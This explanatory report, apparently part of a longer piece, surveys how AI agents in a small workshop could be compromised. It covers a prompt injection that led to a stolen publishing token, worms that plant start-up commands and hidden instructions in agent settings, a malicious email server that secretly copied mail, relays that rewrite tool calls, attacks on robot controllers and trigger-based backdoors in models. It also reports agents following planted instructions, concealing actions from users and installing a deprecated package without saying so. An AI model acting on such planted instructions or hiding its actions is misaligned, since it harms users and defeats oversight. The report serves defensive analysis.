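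### A stolen publishing token

Cline CLI is a programming agent that developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish a new version, 2.3.0, with an added instruction to install OpenClaw as well. In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News, Cline's maintainers said they had found no other change and no malicious behaviour, but had neither authorised nor intended the installation.

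The version remained current for about eight hours. StepSecurity, which monitors software packages, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, and Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. That is a fair judgement of what happened, but the thief could have used the token to publish any code, and it would have been downloaded just as many times.

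The thief probably got the token through another agent. Cline had set up Claude to read and answer every new report that users filed on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a prompt injection in a report's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then reach the automated process that publishes new versions and holds the tokens for doing so. The Hacker News treats this as the way the thief got in, which would mean that a prompt injection against one agent led to an unauthorised change in thousands of copies of another. Nobody has identified the thief.

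Some tokens are easier to get because they are in packages that anyone can download. Check Point, an Israeli security company, looked at about 46,500 published packages and found that 428 contained a Claude Code settings file the publisher had included by accident. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, about one in thirteen of these files, or only about thirty in total, held working credentials for npm, GitHub or Hugging Face.

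A tool can change even when the owner has told the PC to run one exact version of it, because it usually depends on dozens of other packages, each with its own publisher. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server at the security company Corelight that ran with fifteen different sets of these packages over five weeks, although its configuration named a single release. The launcher fetched the packages again whenever it rebuilt the server, and 23 of the 69 changed, including the one that handles encryption.

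No attacker was involved at Corelight, but one who had taken over the publishing account of any of those packages could have put code into the server at its next rebuild without changing the server's version number. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them also fetched underlying packages afresh. The sample came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own laboratory, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

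If the workshop's arm server had this problem, the people able to change it would include publishers whose names the owner has never seen.

### Worms that write to an agent's settings

A worm is a malicious program that spreads copies of itself without anyone directing each step. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud began using programming agents to stay on infected computers. Its operator had taken over one npm maintainer's account and on 19 May used it to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages, according to Carlsen-Phelan, in *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*. The infection then went through several stages:

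1. A developer installed or updated one of the packages, and its hidden code collected credentials from the computer.
2. The code added a start-up command to the project's Claude Code settings, and a similar entry for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.
3. The next time the developer opened the project, the harness or the editor ran the command, which started the theft again.
4. The program searched the disk for other projects with such settings and added the same entry to them.

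Removing the infected package did not undo the second and fourth stages. Uninstalling an npm package deletes only that package's files. The start-up command was in the project's settings and the program it launched was in the project folder, so both remained. Mini Shai-Hulud also installed background services outside any project. A developer who removed the package would have restarted the malware the next time they opened Claude Code.

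The harness runs start-up commands before the model receives anything from the user, so the model had no chance to refuse. In some other tools, the program would run only if the model agreed to run it. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes how the worm added a request to the rule files of tools such as Cursor for the model to run the program and not mention it to the user.

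Tenable also found that the worm added its command after any existing ones. The developer's own start-up commands continued to work, so the developer had little reason to open the settings file.

In June, a related worm called Miasma infected 57 npm packages and also used stolen credentials to write directly to projects on GitHub, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. It altered five projects belonging to one developer within 49 seconds. Each change carried the name of GitHub's automated helper and a routine title about updating dependencies. The npm versions of those projects were clean, so there was no infected package to remove. Downloading a copy of an altered project did no harm, but opening it in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code could start the worm.

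SafeDep found the same start-up command in 123 projects, which is a minimum because GitHub's search does not cover everything. In one project, which belonged to Microsoft, the attacker used a contributor's stolen token and backdated the change to 2020 to make it look like old work.

Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes a successor worm that reached 73 Microsoft projects and explains how it kept spreading after its packages were removed from the public registries npm and PyPI. Once the worm had a victim's GitHub token, it added its settings to every project the victim could write to. When a colleague opened one of these projects, the worm stole their token too and could repeat the process. The malware could also give its packages valid provenance attestations (signed statements of where and how a package was built), and it threatened to delete the user's files if anyone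 cancelled the stolen token, which complicates the clean-up.

The worms searched for programming tools by name, but they could also affect an office agent on the same computer. If a contractor opens an infected project in Claude Code on the workshop's PC while repairing the arm server, the worm runs with his account's permissions. If that account can read the mail token, the worm can copy it.

### Project files that agents trusted on opening

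The start-up commands that the worms used were a normal feature. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder so that everyone on a team has the same set-up. Anyone allowed to edit the project can also edit that file. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu tested for Check Point what a hostile project could do with it (*Caught in the Hook*, 2026).

Their first test project contained a start-up command that opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malicious code. Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, with a note that it might run files "with your permission". They clicked yes, expecting a second prompt about the command, but the calculator opened at once.

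The second project listed an MCP server and the command to start it, and included a setting that approved such servers in advance. This time the calculator opened before the two researchers had answered the trust question. In the third test, the project's settings changed the address where Claude Code sends its requests, and the user's access key went to the new address, again before the trust question was answered. With that key, the researchers could read and alter files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic.

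Anthropic fixed each problem between 19 and 61 days after Check Point reported it, the last in December 2025. Claude Code now gives a clearer warning, waits for approval before starting any MCP server, and sends no requests until the user has accepted the folder. Check Point published its findings only after all the fixes. It describes its own tests and reports no victims.

The fixes did not remove start-up commands, and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm used them five months later. Carlsen-Phelan writes that the worm's commands ran with no prompt or confirmation, which seems to contradict Anthropic's fix. Both can be true if the developers had already accepted the folder, as they would have for a project they used every day. Fogel makes a similar point about VS Code, where people click to trust a colleague's project by reflex. The on-screen question is whether they trust the project's authors, but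 their answer doesn't help if someone has stolen an author's token.

According to ETN, Check Point believes the flaws are gone but the wider problem remains, because many programming agents automatically trust the settings and instructions that come with a project. A case from October 2026 supports this. The security company Forever found an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, and nobody knew how it had got there. A website can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports what happened when the company tested this.

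When a user who had worked with Codex in the Downloads folder before gave it any task there, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, then installed the package the file named, which in most attempts was a harmless substitute. The file was long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the researchers say Codex refused a short request to install the package. They wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool but saved a harmful settings change about half the time. After one successful attack on Codex, every later session on that computer runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens.

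### Who controls a tool, and where it runs

In the largest of the studies, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results as percentages of different groups, but does not always name the group.

| Finding | Percentage | Group it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions or behaviour hidden in a tool) | 22% | MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious |
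| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | The same flagged MCP servers |
| The same two findings for skills | 26% and 0% | Skills, apparently only flagged ones |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, apparently only flagged ones |
| Ox could identify an owner of the source | 70%, against 93% for npm packages | MCP servers; the article does not say whether all or only flagged ones |
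| Runs on the publisher's own computers | 67% | Apparently MCP servers, all or flagged |
| Malicious in the first version Ox observed | 82% | Can only be components that Ox judged malicious, perhaps only MCP servers |

The 82% in the last line is the share of malicious components that were already malicious when Ox first saw them, not the share of all half a million components that were malicious. An owner could not have caught these by comparing a new version with a clean old one. Several of the malicious ClawHub skills that Antiy dissected fit this pattern, as they were at version 1.0.0.

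Ox may also have first observed some tools after they were published, so the 82% could include tools that turned malicious before Ox looked at them. The figure also counts components, not installations. Only a handful of components made up the skills.sh clones, which turned malicious after gaining users, but their counters reached 1.7 million. An owner could therefore be more likely to encounter a tool that changes after installation than the remaining 18% suggests.

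The 67% matters most for the row on remote operators, because outsiders cannot check the code these servers run. If the 70% describes all MCP servers, OX Security could not tell who owned the source of nearly a third of them. OX Security also says that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review.

Ox, Koi, Antiy, Snyk, Tenable, Check Point and the employers of Carlsen-Phelan and Fogel all sell security products, so they benefit when the danger looks large. People with no such interest have confirmed some of the incidents. Cline's maintainers described the break-in at their own project, Anthropic published notices about all three flaws in Claude Code, and Vercel and GitHub took down the skills. The totals and percentages have less support because each security company decides for itself what to call malicious.

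### How much skill each route takes

A malicious publisher or remote server operator needs no special skill, because they change their own product and the owner's agent uses the new version. A contractor or someone at the office PC only needs to edit a text file.

An impostor needs slightly more, but can buy most of it. Koi identified the program behind many of the ClawHub skills as one that criminals rent out for 500 to 1,000 dollars a month, and Antiy suspects the attackers used AI to write the skills' long, convincing documentation. The skills.sh campaign also took some patience, with nine days between registering the address and altering the skills.

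Stealing Cline's token probably took expertise, since the route Khan described ran through several automated systems. Writing the first worms and finding the flaws in Claude Code probably did too. But such attacks tend to get easier. In June someone published what appears to be Miasma's code, which according to Dataminr can target fifteen AI tools, so anyone who copies it can skip the hardest part.

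Nearly every documented route depended on the owner doing something routine, such as installing a skill, accepting an update or opening a project folder. Owners did not have to ignore a warning or choose a bad password. In the Cline case, the users who received the altered version were those who kept their software up to date.

Sometimes the agent chooses what to install. A developer may ask it to set up a connection to GitHub and leave it to find the right MCP server. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a study by the security company Glow Labs of sessions in which agents had installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. Because the study covered only sessions with an abandoned server, the figure does not show how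 often agents make this mistake. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Four serious flaws in these servers will not be fixed, although nobody has yet seen an attacker use them.

### Whether anyone has reached a robot arm

No published account of these incidents describes an intruder reaching a robot arm. Most of the malicious code targeted developers' passwords, cloud accounts, publishing tokens and cryptocurrency, which a thief can use or sell from anywhere. The intruder in the Cline incident installed a second agent and, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing with it.

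Fogel's account of the successor to Miasma comes closest to describing a route to machinery. The successor's code finds other computers that the victim's machine can log in to, copies itself to them and runs there. One of those computers could be a PC that controls a robot, but Fogel names no such case. He read the code without running it.

An intruder in the workshop would need fewer steps to reach the robot arm, because the arm server runs on the office PC. The mail token is on the same machine, so someone who came for the token would also find the means to move the arm.

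## Harm through email and reports

Most intruders in the documented cases wanted passwords and tokens, and a business mailbox often contains both. Control of the mailbox also lets an intruder write to every customer in the owner's name. In the workshop, the agent's "email access" covers four powers: reading the owner's mail, sending mail as her, changing the mailbox's rules, and receiving password-reset messages from other services.

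### Four powers in one mailbox

Suppose the workshop uses Gmail. Google offers software separate permissions to view messages, to send them, and to change settings and filters. It also offers a single permission to read, write and send. An agent that answers customers has to read and send, so its developer may well ask for the combined permission. None of Google's permissions separates password-reset messages from other mail, so an agent that can read the text of an order can also read a reset link.

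A changed agent that can read email could collect customers' drawings, suppliers' quotes and years of correspondence. The messages would stay in place, so the owner would see nothing unusual in her inbox. The intruder could then use email to get the data out of the office. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), an analysis of MCP servers, found that servers for email and other communication ranked highest as outlets for private data, because they are designed to send messages to outsiders. Across all categories, 27.2% of servers had at least one tool that an attacker could exploit.

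An altered agent that can send email can cost a customer money directly. Suppose a thief changes the agent so that its replies about payment contain the thief's bank account number. A customer who owes 1,800 euros gets that number from the workshop's usual address, in the same thread as the order, with the right quantity and collection day, and sends the money to the thief.

Nothing about the sender's address would cause the customer's mail system to block this message. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current standard for checking the domain (the part after the @ sign) in a sender's address. A domain's owner can ask receiving systems to validate the use of the domain, and can state how they should treat mail that fails. This helps against a stranger who sends a message from another server using the workshop's address.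 But the changed agent uses the workshop's own account, so its mail correctly passes as coming from the workshop's domain. The check does not cover who wrote the text or whether anyone has altered the agent.

If the customer writes back to query the new account number, a changed agent with permission to edit filters could hide the question from the owner by adding a filter that moves such messages out of the inbox. The filter is part of the Gmail account, so it keeps working after the owner restores every file on the office PC. Whoever repairs the agent has to check the mailbox's settings too. An ordinary agent could not change the most sensitive settings, including who can manage the mailbox, because Google restricts them to administrative use.

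Password resets extend the harm to other companies' systems. Many services let a user choose a new password through an emailed link. A person who controls the agent could request a link from the workshop's metal supplier, get the agent to pass it on, and then order metal on the workshop's account. The supplier could prevent this by also asking for a code from the owner's phone.

An altered tool can cause harm through email even when the email tool itself is unchanged. In a demonstration in *Trivial Trojans* (2025), instructions from a weather server led an AI assistant to fetch data from a separate banking server, and the data then went to the attacker. *Trivial Trojans* lists Gmail as another possible target, with private messages, access tokens and password-reset emails at risk. In the workshop, an altered tool for converting drawings could misuse the mailbox in the same way.

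### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had written an MCP server that let agents send mail through its service. It had put the code on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025 somebody else copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, whose software flagged the package, the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address belonging to the package's publisher. The model was told only that the email had been sent, so it had nothing to refuse. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and that its own service remained secure.

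The added line copied outgoing mail but gave no access to anyone's inbox. Koi lists password resets among the messages at risk. These would have been resets that a business sent to its users, so the users' accounts were in danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* says the line let the server reset passwords itself, which Koi did not claim.

Koi published its findings on 25 September, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) listed the altered versions as malicious the next day. The publisher did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* notes that copies already installed kept sending mail to the same address after the deletion.

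*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) treats the case as an example of an attacker who builds trust before turning malicious, and notes that the people affected were those who always ran the latest version, which is common practice. The publisher may have built that trust in only about two days, much less than the "months" for which Koi describes tools staying legitimate. The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16, which followed the clean versions, to 17 September.

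### How much mail the publisher received

The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi's estimate of the damage, which it calls a guess, starts from a weekly figure:

- 1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi writes that people downloaded the package 1,500 times "every single week". A few months at that rate would have produced far more than 1,643 downloads, so the weekly figure probably describes the package's only full week. This does not by itself make the estimate wrong, because Koi multiplied only one week's downloads. But the estimate treats each download as a separate organisation, which is hard to defend.

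According to npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014), the registry's download counter includes every package file it delivers, whether to a person, an automated build system, a mirror (a server that keeps a copy of the registry) or a bot that downloads everything for analysis. Each mirror fetches each version once, so releasing sixteen versions in a few days would inflate the total. If fifty mirrors and bots had each fetched all sixteen, 800 of the 1,643 downloads would have come from them and not from users.

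Koi gives no data for the other two assumptions, that a fifth of the downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. If half the 1,643 downloads were automatic and each real user downloaded four versions on average, there would have been about 205 users. If a fifth of them were active, about 41 organisations would have sent a total of 400 to 2,100 emails a day, roughly a seventh of Koi's estimate.

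These inputs are also guesses, and the true number could be higher. npm does not count repeat installations from a copy already on the user's computer, and one company with a large mailing list could outweigh all the small users. Infosecurity Magazine gives Koi's starting point as 15,000 users, but a fifth of that would be 3,000 organisations, not 300. Postmark could probably have counted the copies, since its logs record blind-copy recipients, but it gave no number in its statement. Neither Postmark nor Koi names a victim.

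For a single business, its own share matters more than the total. If the workshop's agent sent twenty emails a day through an altered server, after five working days the server's publisher would have a hundred emails containing the workshop's quotes, drawings and customers' addresses.

### False reports

The agent's reports can also do harm if they are false and people act on them. If the agent invoices a customer for twenty plates when the arm cut twelve, the customer overpays. If it reports that the plates are four millimetres thick when they are three, someone may bolt on a motor that is too heavy for them. The owner can correct such a report and contact everyone who relied on it.

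A false report can also hide another harm, as in NVIDIA's test of Codex, where the summary left out the five-minute pause to conceal it. Similarly, the day's summary might list a reply to a customer but leave out the copy that went to a competitor. Correcting the summary would not get the drawing back. Such omissions also tend to go uncorrected for longer than other false reports. A customer who receives twelve plates will complain about an invoice for twenty, but nobody outside the workshop expects to be told about the copy.

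A single false figure in a report can cause a customer to be overcharged and also hide a theft. If someone is stealing aluminium, the report might say that twenty plates went to a customer who received twelve. The customer is then billed for eight extra plates, and the missing metal appears to have been delivered.

An intruder can cause a false report without persuading the model to write one. The model may write an honest report based on false information, such as a tool's false confirmation or a false reading from the machine, or somebody may alter the report after the model writes it.

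### A relay between the agent and its model

The workshop's agent contacts its model provider directly. Other users send their requests through a relay, a service that passes messages between an agent and one or more providers. They do this because it costs less or because a provider does not serve their region. The relay has to decrypt each message to forward it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest relay could do with this access.

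A response r from the model has two parts: the text, which a person may read, and a structured part c, which contains any tool calls. The agent acts on c. On a direct connection, c is what the model produced. A relay can replace it with a different version, c′, and the agent will carry that out as long as the format is valid, because nothing ties the call to the model. Luo and colleagues say an attack succeeds when two conditions hold:

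exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

The first condition is that the action carried out differs from the one the model issued. The second is that everything a person can inspect afterwards looks much as it would have without the attack.

The relay can swap one tool for another, change the values in a call, insert a call after the model has refused, or alter the marker that makes the agent stop. It can also change messages sent to the model, including tool results. If an altered call no longer fits the text around it, the relay can have the same model reword that text, so the style still matches.

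Suppose the workshop used such a relay and its model requested a reply to one customer. The relay could add a second address to the call. The agent's transcript would accurately record the request the agent received, with two recipients, but would not show that the model had named only one. With postmark-mcp, by contrast, the extra address never appeared in the request the agent received.

Luo and colleagues call the version of this attack that affects programmers "False-Green Verification", because programming tools usually show a passed test in green. The code passes its public tests and the agent reports a verified fix, but the relay has inserted a security flaw that those tests do not cover. In one demonstration, Claude Code was fixing a small bug in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The relay changed one line so that the site displayed text from strangers without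 first making it safe, which could have let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. All the tests passed with each of the five models the researchers tried.

They also ran larger tests with the same five models, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Zhipu AI and MiniMax:

| Test | Result when the relay altered responses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Django: 12 bugs, 60 attempts | A hidden security check failed in 69.0% | 10.5% without an attack |
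| APPS: 100 programming problems per model | 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour | 0% without an attack |
| Agent Security Bench: agents in ten occupations | The agent carried out the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks | 42.6% for prompt injection in the user's request |
| AgentDojo: 949 cases across four settings, including banking and travel | The agent carried out the attacker's action in 72.5% | The user's own task still succeeded in 50.3% |

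The 69.0% for Django must include some fixes that failed the public tests, because only 51.7% of attempts passed them. A developer would probably have rejected the fixes that failed. Together, the two percentages imply that between 21% and 52% of attempts passed the public tests but failed the hidden check. The 99.7% for APPS covers only solutions that passed the public tests. Since 62.4% of solutions did, about 62% of all the APPS tasks ended with a solution that passed the public tests but failed the hidden check.

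Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the relay attack and prompt injection are not directly comparable. An injection works only if the model follows it, while the relay acts after the model has finished. The main figures also come from single runs on a relay that the researchers operated themselves.

Luo and colleagues conclude that nothing a developer routinely looks at reveals the change. This is fair for test results and the agent's own summary, but less so for the code, where an expert reviewer could find the altered line. A statistical comparison with the model's normal output also flagged 54.2% of the altered runs, even after the relay had reworded the text, though few developers would think to run one. As a remedy, Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the part of each response that determines the action.

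It is less clear how often relays do this. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 25 popular agent applications accepted a user's own key or a custom address for the model, but that does not mean most people use a relay. They also cite Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, who tested 428 relays on public markets for *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). Nine inserted code into responses, and 17 used login details that the researchers had planted as bait. Most relays were not caught doing either, but users cannot easily tell which ones are honest.

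The workshop could end up with a relay the owner didn't choose, because the address where the agent sends its requests is a setting. Donenfeld and Vanunu's third test project changed this setting in Claude Code.

### Why a changed agent cannot vouch for itself

At six in the evening the report says that the arm cut twenty plates and that the agent sent one reply. The owner would like to take this as a sign that nobody has changed her agent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the report should reassure her:

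odds of a change after reading = odds before reading × P(normal report | changed) ÷ P(normal report | intact)

An intruder who controls the report will make it look like an intact agent's report, so a normal report is equally likely whether or not someone has changed the agent. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that someone had changed the agent should still think so after a month of normal reports. But if she counts the plates herself, and a changed agent would produce the wrong number half the time, a correct count roughly halves that chance.

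The argument applies when the same altered component affects both the action and the report. For example, an altered email server sends the message and also supplies the confirmation on which the model bases its report. A relay can also alter both the call and the report. But if someone has only planted a false note in the agent's memory, the agent might openly report that it copied a stranger into an email. An odd line in a report is therefore worth following up, even though a normal report gives little reassurance.

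Asking the agent whether anyone has changed it does not help. With postmark-mcp, even an honest model would have said no, because it could not see the code of its email tool. A dishonest relay might not pass the model's real answer to the owner.

A second agent that checks the first has the same weakness if it reads only the first agent's reports. It may also share the altered settings or relay. It is useful when it has its own connection to a record that the first agent cannot write to, though the owner can often read that record herself.

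### Checks that do not pass through the agent

The workshop has several such records. Each one covers only part of the report:

| Statement in the report | Independent record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One reply sent" | The mail provider's log | Extra recipients and unreported messages | A wrong price or bank account, unless she opens the message |
| "Twenty plates cut" | A count of the finished plates | Missing or surplus parts | The wrong size or alloy |
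| "Four millimetres thick" | A measurement with callipers | Plates of the wrong thickness | Flaws inside the metal |
| "Invoice paid" | The bank statement | Money that never arrived | Whether the customer is late or has paid a thief |

The mail log would have exposed postmark-mcp, because anyone who looked would have seen the same unfamiliar address on every message. Postmark's *messages api* describes a record of each sent message that lists the main, copied and blind-copied recipients. According to Postmark's *A completely redesigned email activity*, the company's website also shows these recipients, with the delivery status for each.

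Comparing totals would not have revealed the copies. Postmark counts an email to several recipients as one message, so its log and the agent's report would have shown the same number sent. The owner has to compare the addresses before Postmark deletes the records. It keeps them for 45 days by default, though customers can choose a period between 7 and 365 days. With the default, the record of the first copies would have disappeared at about the start of November.

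The "sent" folder is a weaker check than the provider's log. Google's broadest Gmail permission lets a program delete messages permanently, so an agent that has it could send an email and then delete the sent copy. The owner should open the log herself, preferably on her phone, because if she asks the agent to fetch it, she is relying on the agent to report it accurately.

She does not have time to read every message. If the workshop sends forty emails a day and a changed agent tampers with one, checking three at random gives her only a 7.5% chance of finding it. She could read the list of all forty recipients in a minute or two, but that would not reveal a false bank account in a message to a real customer. To catch that, she could compare the account number in each day's invoices with the one on her bank card, or ask customers to telephone before they pay into a new account.

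An order that never reaches the report is harder to find. If a changed agent hides a customer's emailed order and doesn't cut the plates, the log of sent mail, the stack of plates and the report will all match. The owner would have to check the email provider's record of incoming mail, or wait for the customer to call about the missing plates.

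## Harm through a robot arm

The workshop's robot arm could spoil metal, damage itself or injure somebody, and the workshop cannot reverse a cut the way it can refund a false invoice. The agent needs only an ordinary tool call to start the arm, so how much harm a change to the agent can do depends on what lies between that call and the motors.

### From an instruction to a movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot controlled by a language model into three modules. The language model plans by breaking a request into steps. A translation module turns each step into commands that the machine accepts, and the hardware carries them out. Sensors then report the result to the model, which can correct its plan.

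An industrial arm also has a controller with levels of its own, which Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues set out in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017). With the protective functions added, the workshop's arm has five layers:

| Layer | What happens to the order for twenty plates | What somebody could change | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task plan | The model reads the order and decides what to cut, from which metal | Instructions, skills, memory or the model itself | The wrong quantity or metal, or a job nobody ordered |
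| Skill call | The arm server turns the "cut part" request into a job for the controller | The server's code, or values it adds, such as the speed | The arm does something the model did not request |
| Motion planning | The controller works out the cutter's path and timing | The stored description of the arm, the cutter or the metal | A path that runs through a clamp, or too much force |
| Motor control | The controller compares each joint's position with the path and corrects the motors | Tuning and calibration values | A small error in every cut, or violent movements |
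| Safety functions | Separate circuits or software stop the arm if someone opens the gate or the arm exceeds a limit | The limits, or the software behind them | The arm keeps moving when it should stop |

Robot engineers often call a ready-made action such as "cut part" a skill. In the workshop, such an action is called a tool, and "skill" means the written guide to cutting plates.

Each layer mostly accepts what the layer above sends. The controller receives a correctly formatted job but no information about the email that led to it, and the model receives no information about how the motors are tuned. Checking the format doesn't show whether a movement is safe, because that depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

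An intruder on the office PC can directly change only the first two layers. The other three are in the robot controller, which the PC reaches with the arm server's login. Whether the intruder can change them too depends on what that login allows and on the controller's own protections.

### A changed tool under a trusted name

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, by Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), is a threat model (a systematic list of possible attacks) for a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. An on-site server assembles the model's input, receives the plan and sends commands to the robot over a wireless link.

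Nagaraja and colleagues mark six places where data passes between a protected part of this system and something outside it. At each, they use a standard checklist called STRIDE to consider whether somebody could pose as someone else, alter data, deny having acted, read secrets, block the service or gain extra rights.

One entry, "malicious tool substitution", fits the workshop closely. Somebody replaces the code of a robot skill but keeps its trusted name. When a plan calls for the skill, the server finds the altered version and sends harmful commands to the robot. In the workshop, a changed "cut part" could add its own speed or start the spindle before the clamp closes. The agent's transcript would still show a correct request for twenty plates. The postmark-mcp package did the same with email.

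The list also includes a contractor who could use maintenance access to reinstall the robot's built-in software with different safety limits. Another entry is an attacker on the wireless link who could alter the messages the robot sends back, so that a failed manoeuvre appears as a success.

Nagaraja and colleagues then trace three attacks from the outside world to a dangerous movement. One starts with a malicious instruction from an operator, one with text placed in front of a camera, and one with a false entry in an outside source that the model consults. In all three, nothing between the entry point and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The server passes on any plan in the right format, even one that calls for full speed in a confined space. False content that enters the robot's stored memory can also reappear in later planning cycles.

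No part of the modelled system keeps a signed log, so after an accident investigators could not reliably tell whether a movement came from an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or tampering on the network.

This is an analysis of a design, and nobody tested it on a robot. The system that Nagaraja and colleagues described lacks the check, but real robots can have one. Cardenas and colleagues, for instance, put software between OpenClaw and their robots that could refuse any action the model proposed. The threat model also leaves out attackers who start with privileged access to a computer and anyone who tampers with the language model before delivery.

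### Taking over an ABB arm

In 2017, Quarta and colleagues attacked an industrial robot arm and provided the foundational evidence that an intruder can reach the lower layers. The arm was an ABB IRB140 with six joints and a payload of six kilograms. It stood in a cage, and the whole installation cost about 75,000 dollars.

The researchers considered attackers on the network and attackers on site. A network attacker might come in through another computer in the factory or through the link a robot's manufacturer uses for remote maintenance. An on-site attacker could be the operator, or a contractor who plugs a device into an open socket on the controller. Neither kind needed inside knowledge, because the manuals and the controller software were free to download.

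The team did not need a valid password, because flaws in the controller's software let them take over its main computer across the network. They could then load altered software onto the teach pendant, the handheld unit with a screen that an operator uses to steer and program the arm. ABB fixed most of the flaws after the team reported them.

Quarta and colleagues sort the possible attacks on a robot into five classes:

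1. Altering the control loop: changing the values that govern how closely the motors follow the planned path, or the stored limits and dimensions of the arm.
2. Altering the displayed state: showing the operator something false about what the robot is doing.
3. Altering the real state: for example, switching from manual to automatic mode without the operator's knowledge.
4. Tampering with production logic: changing the program that says what the robot should make.
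5. Tampering with calibration: giving the controller false information about the positions of the joints.

For the first class, they halved one tuning value for one joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The arm strayed from the line by less than 2 mm. Even an error that small can ruin a part, depending on the work. Screw holes 2 mm out of place would make most of the workshop's mounting plates useless.

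For the second, they changed the software on the teach pendant. Its screen showed manual mode with the motors off when the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who believed the screen might walk up to an arm that an intruder could start at any moment.

The team did not carry out the most destructive attack. They loaded false calibration values onto the controller, but instead of starting the arm, they showed the files to a technician who normally operated it. He confirmed that the values would damage the arm. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, though the decision not to run the attack is understandable given the robot's price.

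The fourth class would be the easiest for an altered agent, because the controller already accepts jobs from the arm server. The intruder would need only the authority that the owner gave the agent, not a flaw in the controller.

The experiment is nine years old and covered only one model of controller. But factories cannot always install fixes promptly, since an update may stop production or introduce new faults. Quarta and colleagues also sent a survey to 50 specialists, and 20 replied. More than half of them did not consider a cyberattack on a robot realistic, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment.

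*Rogue Robots* (Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, 2017) counted 28 robots from five manufacturers that anyone on the internet could reach, along with 83,673 industrial routers, the devices that connect machines to outside networks. At least 5,105 of the routers required no password. Most of the routers were probably not connected to robots, so the router figures are better evidence of carelessness across industry than of the number of robot arms at risk.

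Much of the later research has shifted to attacks on the language model. Huang and colleagues survey experiments that use prompts to make a model command harmful movements, several of which have succeeded on real robots. The experiments also showed that many of the tricks that make a chatbot write forbidden text fail on a robot, because the resulting commands contain errors or call functions the robot does not have. An intruder who edits the arm server avoids this problem because the server already produces working commands.

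### Altered code and normal readings

Quarta and colleagues tested a faulty movement and a false display separately. Stuxnet, a worm identified in 2010, had already combined the two outside the laboratory. It altered the code of the controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, making the centrifuges run in ways that damaged them while the operators saw normal readings.

Stuxnet involved no robot arm or language model, and its makers had resources that an enemy of a five-person workshop is unlikely to have. But sabotaging the work and hiding the sabotage is much easier in the workshop. The attackers at Natanz had to falsify readings from industrial equipment, while an altered arm server can both spoil the cut and report success.

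### Backdoors in the model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained it to show when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In two recent experiments, researchers put backdoors into models that control robots, altering the models themselves rather than the files and tools around them.

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) used a small robot car running on ROS 2, widely used software for connecting a robot's parts. The model turns a user's typed instruction into a structured command with a speed, a rate of turn and a duration, which the car carries out. The imagined attacker publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that fits a general model to a particular job. A robot builder downloads it without knowing it contains a backdoor.

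The backdoor's trigger was the phrase "robot car". The model moved the car forward when told to move the car forward, but turned it left when told to move the robot car forward. The phrase is so ordinary that an innocent user could set off the backdoor without an attacker present.

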